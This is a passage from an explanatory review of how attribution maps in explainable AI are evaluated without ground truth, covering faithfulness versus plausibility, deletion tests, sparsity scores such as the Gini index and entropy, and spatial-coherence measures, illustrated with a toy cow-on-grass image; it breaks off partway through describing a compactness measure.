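# Judging attribution maps without ground truth: sparsity, spatial coherence and agreement with human reasoning

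## What an attribution map is and why its correctness cannot be looked up

An attribution map is a list of scores that describe how much each feature of an input contributed to one output of a machine learning model. In a photograph, the features are pixels, and software usually draws the map as a heat map over the picture. In a text, the features are words or fragments of words (tokens), and the map appears as highlighting. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people, have developed dozens of procedures for producing these maps, called attribution methods. Most are for neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions of learned parameters and produce them without any explanation.

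Different attribution methods often give different maps for the same input, so researchers who propose a new method have to argue that its maps are better. They often argue that the maps concentrate on few features (sparsity), form smooth, connected regions (spatial coherence), or match what people would mark, such as the outline of the object in a picture or the words that justify a label. Anyone can see these properties in a map, but it is harder to tell whether a map that has them is correct, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

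### Definition and main methods

Wang and Wang (2022) formally define attribution methods in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. Let the model *f* take an input *x* of *d* numbers and return one score per class, such as "cow" or "horse". An attribution method for *f* and a chosen class takes *x* and returns *d* numbers, φ(*x*) = (φ₁, …, φ_d), where φ_j is the score of feature *j*. A map therefore depends on the input, the model and the class, and the same photograph can have quite different maps for "cow" and "horse". Scores can be negative or positive, and a feature can be a patch of pixels instead of a single pixel, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the same kind of definition for language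 models, with one score per input token.

Six methods come up again and again in the literature:

- The gradient method scores each feature by how fast the class score changes when that feature changes slightly.
- Integrated Gradients accumulates such gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.
- Grad-CAM takes the activation patterns of a late layer in an image network, weights them by their gradients, adds them up and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image.
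- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features.
- SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average effect on the output when it joins different subsets of the other features.
- LIME switches parts of the input on and off, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs and takes its coefficients as the scores.

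*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a single scheme that covers four of these methods (the gradient method, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME). Each approximates the model near the input with a simpler model. They differ in which inputs count as near and in how they measure the approximation's error, so two methods can produce different maps for the same prediction even when both are computed correctly.

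### Why there is no answer key

Measuring a classifier's accuracy is easy because people have labelled the test pictures. No such labels exist for attribution maps, since writing them would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. An engineer with access to a network can read every weight and intermediate value, but the computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and no value in it gives a pixel's share of the result. Those shares have to be derived by the attribution method, whose correctness is in doubt.

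People cannot determine whether an attribution map is correct by inspecting it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that if people understood a model well enough to judge an interpretation of it, they would not need the interpretation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct maps to train or test against.

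There is also no single correct answer to look up, because "importance" has several definitions, and they conflict even for the simplest models. Wang and Wang illustrate this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature *x_j* by a weight *w_j* and adds up the products. The importance of feature *j* could be the weight *w_j*, which is how much the output would change if the feature increased by one unit, or the product *w_j x_j*, which is how much the feature adds to this particular output. For the output 5*x*₁ + *x*₂, with *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 3, the first feature is five times as important as the second by weight. But the second is six times as important as the first by contribution, because it adds 3 to the output and the first adds 0.5.

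Both answers are right, one about sensitivity and the other about contribution. Only the contributions add up to the output, here 3.5. Many researchers want this property, known as completeness, and Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP are designed around it. But calculating a contribution requires choosing a baseline, the value that represents the feature's absence. Zero is a natural baseline for a word count, but less so for a pixel, where zero means black and black can be informative.

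So even a fully understood model with two weights has two defensible maps. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and there are more definitions to choose from. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any interpretation simplifies the model and so loses information, so some inputs will always reveal a difference between the interpretation and the model. They call for measuring how faithful an interpretation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

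### A cow on grass

A toy case with a known answer makes the criteria easier to distinguish. In a 4×4-pixel image, a cow fills the central 2×2 block and the bottom row is grass. Each of the four pixels in that row has a greenness of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score for "cow" is the average greenness of the bottom row, so for this image it is 1.

This is a poor way to detect cows, but trained models have done much the same. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) mentions a well-known classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow correctly shows what this bad classifier relies on, even though it matches the animal's outline poorly.

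Now compare four maps of the cow image, each with scores that sum to 1:

- the grass map, with 0.25 on each pixel of the bottom row;
- the cow map, with 0.25 on each pixel of the cow;
- the one-pixel map, with 1 on a single pixel of the cow;
- the uniform map, with 1/16 on every pixel.

The grass map is the faithful one, and in this example the rival definitions of importance agree on it. Raising the greenness of a bottom-row pixel changes the output at a rate of 0.25, and each such pixel adds 0.25 × 1 to the output. Every other pixel has a rate of zero and adds nothing. Integrated Gradients and SHAP would return the same map with zero greenness as the baseline. Completeness does not distinguish this map from the others, because all four sum to 1, the model's output.

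### Faithfulness, plausibility and legibility

Someone who saw only the picture and the four maps would probably choose the cow map. They would be mistaking plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, for faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two. They also mention readability, which is the same idea as legibility, or how easily a person can read a map whether or not it is correct.

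The cow map is plausible and legible but unfaithful. The grass map is just as legible and is faithful, but it looks like a mistake. The one-pixel map is very easy to read, but it highlights a pixel that doesn't affect the model's output. Terms vary in this literature. Some authors call plausibility "persuasiveness", and faithfulness is also called "fidelity", "correctness" or "truthfulness".

Researchers measure plausibility either by asking people to rate the explanations or by computing the similarity between a map and the features that people marked as important. The similarity can be a correlation between the map's scores and people's scores, or a measure of overlap with an annotation mask, which is the set of pixels or words that people marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes computing similarity as cheaper and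 more common than asking for ratings, but argues against using plausibility as a criterion at all.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why the distinction matters with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation of it. If the judge takes the interpretation for the model's real reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels, because labels record what a model ought to do, and an interpretation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

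The harm from this confusion depends on the model. When a model relies on the object, a faithful map highlights the object and a plausibility score ranks that map highest. Wang and Wang note that when a model relies on something else, the faithful map scores low because it accurately shows what the model used. A person who sees an odd map cannot tell whether the attribution method or the model has failed. A reassuring map can also arise when both have failed, a possibility that Dembinsky and colleagues include in their analysis of what a viewer can conclude from a heat map. This happens with the cow map, which looks fine because it fails to show that the model uses the wrong part of the picture.

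### The deletion test

The most widely used tests of faithfulness run the model on edited inputs, without human participants. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the feature with the highest score in the map, usually by overwriting it with black, grey or noise, then runs the model again and records the class score. The researcher repeats this for the remaining features in order of rank. If the map ranks the features well, the class score should fall fast. Some variants remove the lowest-ranked features first, which should hardly change the score. Others start from an empty input and add features in order of rank. Nauta and colleagues advise comparing every result with a random order of removal.

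In the cow image, deleting a pixel means setting its greenness to zero. Some pixels have equal scores, so the figures below are averages over random orderings of the tied pixels.

| Map | Pixels deleted first | Class score after four deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Grass map | the bottom row | 0 |
| Uniform map | any four | 0.75 |
| One-pixel map | one cow pixel, then any three others | 0.80 |
| Cow map | the cow | 1 |

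Deleting the bottom row removes the whole score, while deleting the cow changes nothing, whatever colour replaces it. The cow map does even worse than the uniform map, which contains no information about the model, because random deletions sometimes hit the grass.

The test works this well because the model is a sum in which each pixel counts separately, and because the formula applies equally to any sixteen numbers. Neither condition is guaranteed to hold for a trained network. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the first, that parts of the input contribute independently, as an assumption behind all such tests. If either of two patches is enough to produce the output, deleting one has no effect, so a test that removed one patch at a time would wrongly show that neither matters.

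The second condition causes more trouble. A photograph with black holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the class score can fall because the input is strange rather than because the model has lost the information it was using. Wang and Wang showed in 2022 how large this effect can be, using VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Deleting pixels in random order lowered the class score faster than deleting them in the order Grad-CAM gave, so a random map scored better on this test than Grad-CAM's map did.

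Their explanation is that random deletion leaves isolated specks all over the picture, whereas Grad-CAM removes solid regions. The methods that did best in their comparison, including the plain gradient, also scatter their high attribution scores over isolated pixels. To separate the effect of location from that of scatter, they deleted a random selection of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, which put the specks inside Grad-CAM's region. The score then fell faster than under either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one, so both location and scatter had contributed.

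On that network at least, a deletion test that overwrites single pixels penalizes smooth maps for reasons unrelated to how the model handled the original picture. This makes it harder to use the test to judge whether smoother maps are more faithful.

The known fixes for deletion tests also have problems. Retraining the model on edited images makes the test images resemble its training data, but the result then describes the retrained model rather than the original. A generative model can fill the gaps with realistic content, though Nauta and colleagues report a finding that the shape of the removed region can still give away the class. No replacement value is provably free of information. A deletion result is therefore evidence about a map's faithfulness, sometimes good evidence, but it does not establish that the map is correct.

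### Scores that do not involve the model

A deletion test at least runs the model, but most scores for sparsity, spatial coherence and agreement with people don't use the model once the map exists. A sparsity score needs only the numbers in the map, and a spatial coherence score also needs the positions of the pixels. A localization score, which measures how much of the map falls on the object, needs the map and an annotation mask. The cow map came from a model that averages the greenness of the bottom row, but it would get the same scores if the model recognised cows by their shape.

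A good score for sparsity, spatial coherence or agreement with human reasoning is evidence that a map is faithful to the model only if we also assume that the model relies on few features, on connected regions or on the same region as people do, respectively. Each assumption is a factual claim about a particular model, and a good score is not evidence for it.

The two large reviews of evaluation practice sort the criteria differently, and their terms can mislead. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, all with names that begin with "co". Their "correctness" is faithfulness, and their "compactness" covers sparsity. Their "coherence" is plausibility, meaning agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs, and their "continuity" requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. Neither term refers to spatial smoothness, which has no separate property in their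 list. They note that one group had trained a model to produce spatially correlated explanations, but that nobody in the literature they covered had used spatial correlation as an evaluation score.

Dembinsky and colleagues grouped the measures from 362 publications into 41 kinds, which they sorted by seven goals and by five levels of dependence on the model and data. Level I measures use only the explanation and the input, and level II measures also use the model's outputs or internal values. Level III measures edit the input, level IV measures alter or retrain the model, and level V measures require specially prepared data or models. The table shows the two schemes side by side, with the number of publications that the second review lists for each kind of measure.

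| Criterion | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Level | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | compactness | parsimony | I | 51 |
| Spatial coherence | none | parsimony and plausibility | I | 2 |
| Agreement with reference annotations | coherence | plausibility and fidelity | V | 119 |
| Faithfulness, by deletion in order of rank | correctness | fidelity | III | 75 |

The review describes measures at level I as "fully independent of the model". Comparison with human annotations is at the opposite end of the scale, level V, because it needs a dataset with reference answers and shares its entry with tests on artificial data whose designers know what a model should have learned. Despite this position, it is not the measure that probes the model most deeply. The tests on artificial data also explain why the entry counts towards fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues caution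 that comparisons with human annotations tend to reflect plausibility instead.

Plausibility scoring is common. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 33% offered only selected examples. Jin, Li and Hamarneh report from that review that 68 of the 181 papers with quantitative evaluation scored plausibility. That is 37.6% of the 181 and 22% of all 312, and more than scored any of the other eleven properties. The count covers every kind of explanation, including written ones, not just attribution maps. But it leaves out the papers that only showed examples, where readers could judge the explanations by little except whether they looked right.

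The practice has continued since 2020, when the count ends. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models give of their own answers, still names plausibility and faithfulness as the two usual dimensions of evaluation. It reports that most studies measure plausibility by human ratings or by comparison with a human-written explanation.

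## Sparsity: scoring maps by how few features they highlight

A map is sparse when a small share of the features accounts for most of its total score. Researchers often measure the opposite, which they call complexity.

### Ways to measure sparsity

The simplest measure counts the features that score above a threshold. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, count every feature with a non-zero score. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, uses the fraction of features that score above a small positive threshold. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The uniform map of the cow image gives each of the sixteen pixels a score of 0.0625, so it highlights all of them at a threshold of 0.05 and none at 0.1.

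The Gini index needs no threshold. Economists use it to measure inequality of income, and Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to attribution maps. Take the absolute values of the map's *d* scores and sort them upwards, so that v₍₁₎ is the smallest and v₍d₎ the largest. With ‖v‖₁ for their sum, the index is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎ / ‖v‖₁) × (d − k + ½) / d

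The Gini index is 0 when all features have equal scores and close to 1 when a single feature has the entire score. If *m* features share the score equally and the rest have none, the formula reduces to 1 − *m*/*d*. Chalasani and colleagues cite *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), which tests fifteen measures against six desirable properties and finds that only the Gini index has all six. One property is that moving some of the score from a high-scoring feature to a low-scoring one must lower sparsity. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the index under the name "Sparseness" and marks higher values as better.

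Entropy runs in the other direction. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, divide each absolute score by the total to get fractions p₁, …, p_d and calculate

H = − Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

This is 0 when one feature has the whole score and ln *d* when all features have equal shares.

Alongside their count, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose effective complexity, which, unlike these three measures, involves the model. The researcher holds the *k* highest-scoring features at their actual values, lets all the others vary, and measures how much the output differs on average from the original prediction. The effective complexity is the smallest *k* that keeps this average error below a chosen tolerance, so a low value means that a reader needs only the map's top few features to know roughly what the model will output.

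A cruder measure for images is the size of the heat map as a compressed file. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) argues that a good heat map highlights only the relevant regions, so it should compress better than a noisy one. On photographs from ImageNet, the average PNG file was 177 KB for the gradient method, 164 KB for deconvolution (another way of tracing an output back to pixels) and 154 KB for layer-wise relevance propagation. Methods with smaller files did better in the paper's main performance test, but three methods are too few to establish a rule, and smooth maps also compress well. *SketchXplain* (2026) still uses file size, combined with entropy inside small blocks of the image, in the absence of a reliable way to compare visual complexity across different kinds of picture.

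### Scores for the cow image

The table gives the scores for the four maps of the cow image. The model's output is the average greenness of the bottom row. The effective complexity scores use a tolerance tight enough that all four grass pixels have to stay fixed, and they are averaged over random orderings of tied pixels.

| Map | Non-zero pixels | Gini | Entropy | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
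| Grass map | 4 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Cow map | 4 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 14.4 |
| One-pixel map | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Uniform map | 16 | 0 | 2.77 | 13.6 |

Only one of the grass and cow maps is true, but the count, the Gini index and entropy give them identical scores because each map consists of four equal values and twelve zeros. All three measures rank the one-pixel map first, although its pixel has no effect on the output.

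Effective complexity does separate them, but only because it largely tests faithfulness. It holds the top-ranked features fixed, changes the others and measures the effect on the output. This is the reverse of a deletion test and has the same problem. When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez applied the idea to news excerpts, they replaced the low-ranked words with random words from the dataset. This produced incoherent text quite unlike anything in the model's training data.

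### The argument for sparsity

To count a good Gini or entropy score in a map's favour, a researcher needs some further premise. The literature offers three:

- People can take in only a few items. Bhatt and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting low complexity, and Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, describe it as the premise behind complexity measures in general: sparser maps tell people more because they are less work to read.
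- Irrelevant features deserve a score of zero. Chalasani and colleagues want only the truly predictive features to have significant scores.
- Scattered scores are noise. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, reports the assumption that concise maps are easier to interpret and may be more informative because they contain less noise.

The claim about people concerns legibility, so even if true, it gives no reason to think that sparse maps are faithful. The claims about irrelevant features and noise would connect sparsity to faithfulness.

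### How much people can take in

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how an explanation's length affects people's ability to use it. They wrote lists of if-then rules, 2, 5 or 10 lines long, about which foods or medicines would suit an alien, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether changing the facts would change it. The two length experiments recruited 300 online workers and kept 128, excluding the rest mostly for failing practice questions. Each extra line added about a second to the time for a correct answer (1.0 seconds in the food version and 1.2 in the medical version), and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suspect that the difficulty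 affected time rather than accuracy because they had told participants to put accuracy first.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in all. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in every condition. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. A second experiment with lower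 prices gave the same results.

Participants who saw the coefficients were also worse at correcting the model's large overestimate for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The cause was showing the coefficients, not the number of features. The result still suggests that people can have too much to look at, since the difference nearly disappeared when an on-screen note pointed out the unusual apartments.

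In both studies, the short explanations were also complete, because the model used only two features and the rule list had only two lines. A sparse attribution map of a model that uses hundreds of features is short because it leaves features out, and neither study tested how such omissions affect readers.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, came closer to testing the premise. They showed 796 people bar charts of attribution scores for two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The charts displayed between 1 and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly (an estimate of 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06). This is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because the charts helped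 little however many features they displayed, so the number could not have made much difference. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8% with random scores included as a placebo.

*CoAX* (2026) ran virtual experiments with a cognitive model in place of human readers. As the number of attributes shown grew, the simulated readers understood the AI less well without explanations, but better when attribution scores appeared beside the attributes. The result with attribution scores is the opposite of what the premise predicts, though simulated readers are only as reliable as the theory behind them.

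The experiments suggest that longer explanations take longer to use and that people can more easily work through a model with two terms than one with eight. They offer little support for the idea that shorter explanations lead to better judgements about a model. None of them used heat maps, where it is unclear what to count. Lage and colleagues mention the classic estimate that working memory holds about seven items, but an item can be a whole chunk. Their example is the string CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as the names of three agencies than as nine letters. A patch of 5,000 adjoining pixels on a cow's head is probably one item to a viewer, while 50 pixels dotted around the picture may be nearly 50. If the highlighted pixels in each map have equal scores, the Gini index and entropy both rate the 50 dots as sparser. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also calls entropy convenient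 to compute but possibly out of line with how people think of complexity.

### Models that use many features

Irrelevant features should get zero attribution in any faithful map, but this doesn't limit how many features are relevant. A sparsity score improves with every zero, including zeros on features that the model uses.

Suppose the model in the cow example averaged the greenness of all sixteen pixels, and its input were an empty field with a greenness of 1 everywhere. Each pixel would contribute 1/16, so the uniform map would be exactly right. But it would have a Gini index of 0 and an entropy of ln 16, the worst possible values, and every map with unequal scores would do better on both measures. Effective complexity would be 16 for every map, because any pixel left free to vary would change the output, so it would neither favor nor penalize the uniform map.

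Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez give a case in which the right number lies in between. They tested attribution methods on a known formula with six inputs,

f(x) = ⅔ e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin x₂ + x₂

which ignores its last two inputs, x₄ and x₅. The gradient method, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients all gave non-zero scores to exactly the four active inputs, while random scores covered all six. The low count did identify the better maps in this comparison. But a map that highlighted x₀ alone would have had a lower count still, and it would have been wrong about three of the inputs.

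The problem also arises with real data. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for classifiers of satellite and aerial images, points out that when the relevant evidence covers the whole image, an accurate map is close to uniform and gets a poor Gini score for being too complex. A map for a minor class that occupies one corner scores well even if it is no easier to interpret.

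Bhatt and colleagues concede in their definition that a map that uses every feature may be faithful. They object only that it may be too hard to understand. Sun goes further and asks that even a shortlist of the top-scoring items have distinct scores. The grass map would fail that requirement because its four pixels contribute exactly a quarter each.

### Scattered scores and noise

Gradient maps of photographs often look like static. Some of the faint specks are probably errors, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives another explanation for part of the effect. The gradient of a deep network can jump abruptly between neighbouring pixels, so a single large patch that matters to the model may appear in the map as many small separate patches. In one of the paper's experiments, the classifier relied on the background of the picture, and the gradient maps looked very noisy and did not help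 people work out what the classifier was doing. In another, the classifier told leaves apart by very fine details, and the gradient maps looked clean and were useful.

So the specks in a noisy map may be fragments of a broad region that the model uses. If so, deleting the faint ones would raise the sparsity score but make the map less accurate. Small, isolated highlights can also be correct as they are, as with the leaf classifier.

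A result from Bhatt and colleagues could be a reason to doubt that low entropy indicates low noise. A standard way to reduce noise is to average several maps, and they prove that the average is at least as close to the ideal map as the individual maps are on average. But averaging also tends to spread the score across more features. In their example, one method gives two features the scores (−1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1). Each map has an entropy of 0, the minimum. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features, so averaging has removed all the sparsity. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a problem to solve and design ways of combining maps that never raise the entropy.

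### Raising the score for nothing

A researcher can make any map with unequal scores sparser without learning anything more about the model. A map with the scores (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has a Gini index of 0.25. Squaring the scores and dividing by their new total gives about (0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03) and raises the index to 0.42. Entropy also improves, falling from 1.28 to 1.08. Squaring again raises the Gini index to 0.59.

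All these maps rank the features in the same order, so a deletion test, which depends only on the ranking, would give them the same result. But they can't all be right. If the original scores were the features' true contributions to a sum, the first squared map would overstate the largest by a third and understate the smallest by two thirds.

In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) multiplied all the scores in a heat map of a bird photograph by a constant, then applied the softmax function, which exaggerates differences between large and small values. Larger constants concentrated the highlighting in a smaller area. Sparsity, which they define as the highest score divided by the mean, rose each time, while the deletion score stayed the same. They present this as a flaw in deletion tests, because the deletion score does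 not reflect a visible difference between maps. It is just as much a flaw in sparsity scores, because a cosmetic adjustment changed them.

Blank margins also raise the Gini index. Another of Hurley and Rickard's six properties, which *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) states formally, is that appending a zero to a list must increase its sparsity. Adding a one-pixel border to the 4×4 cow image brings the total to 36 pixels, and if the border scores zero, the grass map's index rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Entropy stays the same, so in this respect it is safer for comparing images. Under the formula 1 − *m*/*d*, a map that fills an object evenly also scores higher the smaller the object is.

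### When the model makes the map sparse

Chalasani and colleagues kept the attribution method and changed how they trained the network. They used adversarial training, which makes a model robust to small input changes by training it on examples altered slightly in whatever way most increases its error. For single-layer networks, they proved that this training tends to push a feature's weight towards zero when the feature's average association with the label is smaller than the size of the permitted alteration. In these networks, sparse weights produce sparse Integrated Gradients maps, because each feature's score is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline.

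They then measured the effect on three image datasets and two tabular ones. Adversarial training raised the average Gini index by 0.06 to 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. An L1 penalty, the usual way to make a model's weights sparse, raised the index nearly as much on the tabular datasets (by 0.06 and 0.15). On the image datasets, where the networks had several layers, it raised the index by at most 0.022, so sparse weights are evidently not enough to make a deep network's maps sparse.

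In the single-layer case, the sparser map correctly describes a model that relies on fewer features, and Integrated Gradients itself has not improved. Sparsity scores from different papers are therefore harder to compare, since a method may look concise because of the network it was tested on. Scores also depend on the data. Chalasani and colleagues report changes in the index instead of raw values because some of their inputs were already sparse. Images of handwritten digits, for example, are mostly black, so even an ordinary network gets a high score on them.

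Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found a similar dependence when they pruned a network. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ten ImageNet classes, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. Accuracy stayed near 84% even with 70% of the weights removed. The Gini index rose with light pruning and peaked with about 10% of the weights removed for gradient maps and about 20% for Integrated Gradients. With heavier pruning, the index levelled off according to the paper's results but fell according to its abstract.

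Suwal and colleagues also measured faithfulness with a deletion test that fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours, and the results did not closely follow sparsity. For gradient maps, faithfulness peaked at 20% pruning, near the peak in sparsity. Integrated Gradients maps were sparsest at about 20% pruning, but there they were no more faithful than the unpruned network's maps. They were most faithful at 50% to 70% pruning. The test covered only one small network on ten classes, but it shows that the sparsest maps are not always the most faithful.

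Sparsity also depends on the attribution method. At every level of pruning, Integrated Gradients gave sparser maps than the plain gradient. This may be partly because it multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even if its blackness affects the model's output.

### Choosing between equally faithful maps

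Defenders of sparsity can accept nearly all of this. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez note that the philosophers who praise simple explanations assume the explanations are true, since there is little point in discussing the simplicity of a false one. On this view, a researcher should establish faithfulness first and then use sparsity to choose among the faithful maps. Gomez and colleagues likewise offer their measure as a complement to tests that run the model.

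In a news experiment by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, all three methods gave non-zero scores to all 25 words of an excerpt, so counting non-zero scores could not separate them. Effective complexity was 17 words for the gradient method, 13 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 6 for Integrated Gradients. When they kept only those words and replaced the rest at random, the classifier's prediction stayed the same 77%, 75% and 76% of the time respectively. The 6 words from Integrated Gradients preserved the prediction about as well as the 17 from the gradient method, so a reader would reasonably choose the Integrated Gradients map. However, this is a single excerpt, and the map is good only for identifying the group of words, because its scores had a correlation of just 0.20 with the measured importance of the individual words.

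Showing that two maps are equally faithful is difficult. The map (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its squared version rank the features in the same order, so they tie on any deletion test. A researcher who used sparsity to break the tie would always choose the squared map, even when the original was exactly right. Avoiding this error requires a test that uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Gomez and colleagues propose one that masks the picture step by step and correlates each region's score with the resulting change in the output. For five attribution methods on a bird classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. When the test instead started from a blurred picture and revealed it step by step, the correlations were all slightly below zero.

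## Spatial coherence: scoring maps by how smooth and connected they are

Sparsity scores don't measure spatial coherence, because they ignore where the highlighted pixels are. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, point out that randomly shuffling a map's pixels leaves its Gini index and entropy unchanged, even though it turns a recognizable shape into noise.

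### Visual coherence in SmoothGrad

An early version of the criterion was a judgement by eye. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wanted to clean up the speckled maps that the gradient method gives for photographs. Their method averages the gradient maps of about 50 copies of a photograph, each with random noise added. They argued that the gradient at a single point isn't very meaningful because it fluctuates sharply. When they changed a photograph too slightly for anyone to see, the gradient at one pixel changed a great deal, although the model still classified every version correctly.

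With no correct maps to compare against, "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" relied on visual inspection of maps for 200 random images and reported that SmoothGrad was consistently more "visually coherent" than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. It explained the term with an example: "the highlights are only on the object of interest, not the background". This mixes smoothness with location. The grass map of the cow image is a single connected strip, but it would fail this test because the strip is in the background.

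The judgement also depended on how the software drew the maps. A few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that capping the top 1% of values made the maps look more coherent.

They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does, and the question is still open. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the noise in such maps encodes real features of the model or comes from the method's limitations.

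The word "coherence" has since acquired other meanings that don't involve smoothness. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), it means overlap with the object's outline. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), "coherency" means that a map stays much the same when the method runs again on an image masked by that map.

### Three measures that disagree

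The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes two measures in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. The first is the area of the smallest box that encloses every pixel scoring above a threshold. DFKI credits it to Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. The second, credited to Saifullah and colleagues (2024), is the sum of the absolute differences in score between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels.

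Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, use local entropy instead. They divide the map into patches, calculate the entropy of the scores in each patch as a fraction of its maximum, and average over the patches. They combine this average with the share of the attribution that lies on the edge of the highlighted area, and sort maps into four types: region, boundary, spread and scatter.

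On all three measures, a lower value is supposed to mean a more coherent map. The table gives the values for the cow image, computed with a threshold just above zero for the box and 2×2-pixel patches for local entropy.

| Map | Neighbour differences | Smallest box, in pixels | Local entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Grass map | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Cow map | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| One-pixel map | 4 | 1 | 0 |

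The uninformative uniform map has the best possible score for neighbour differences, and the one-pixel map ranks last. The Gini index, which measures sparsity, reverses this ranking, so a researcher who wants maps to be both sparse and smooth wants two conflicting properties.

The box measure agrees with the Gini index here and so disagrees with the other measure in the same catalogue entry. Local entropy also ranks the uniform map last, because entropy is highest when all the scores in a patch are equal.

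Some of the values depend on where the highlighted pixels happen to lie. The grass map scores better than the cow map on neighbour differences only because three sides of the strip lie on the border of the picture, with no neighbours beyond them to differ from. A full row across the middle would score 2, the same as the cow map. The cow map has a local entropy of 0 because the patch borders cut the cow into four single pixels, and a patch with one highlighted pixel counts as zero. If the cow were one pixel higher and one pixel further left, it would fill a whole patch and its local entropy would be 0.25.

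### Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a measure that avoids rewarding the empty map. They call it Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness, or MST-C, and intend it as a measure of legibility only. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the absolute values of the scores and keep the top 20% of the pixels. In an image of 224×224 pixels, this leaves about 10,000.
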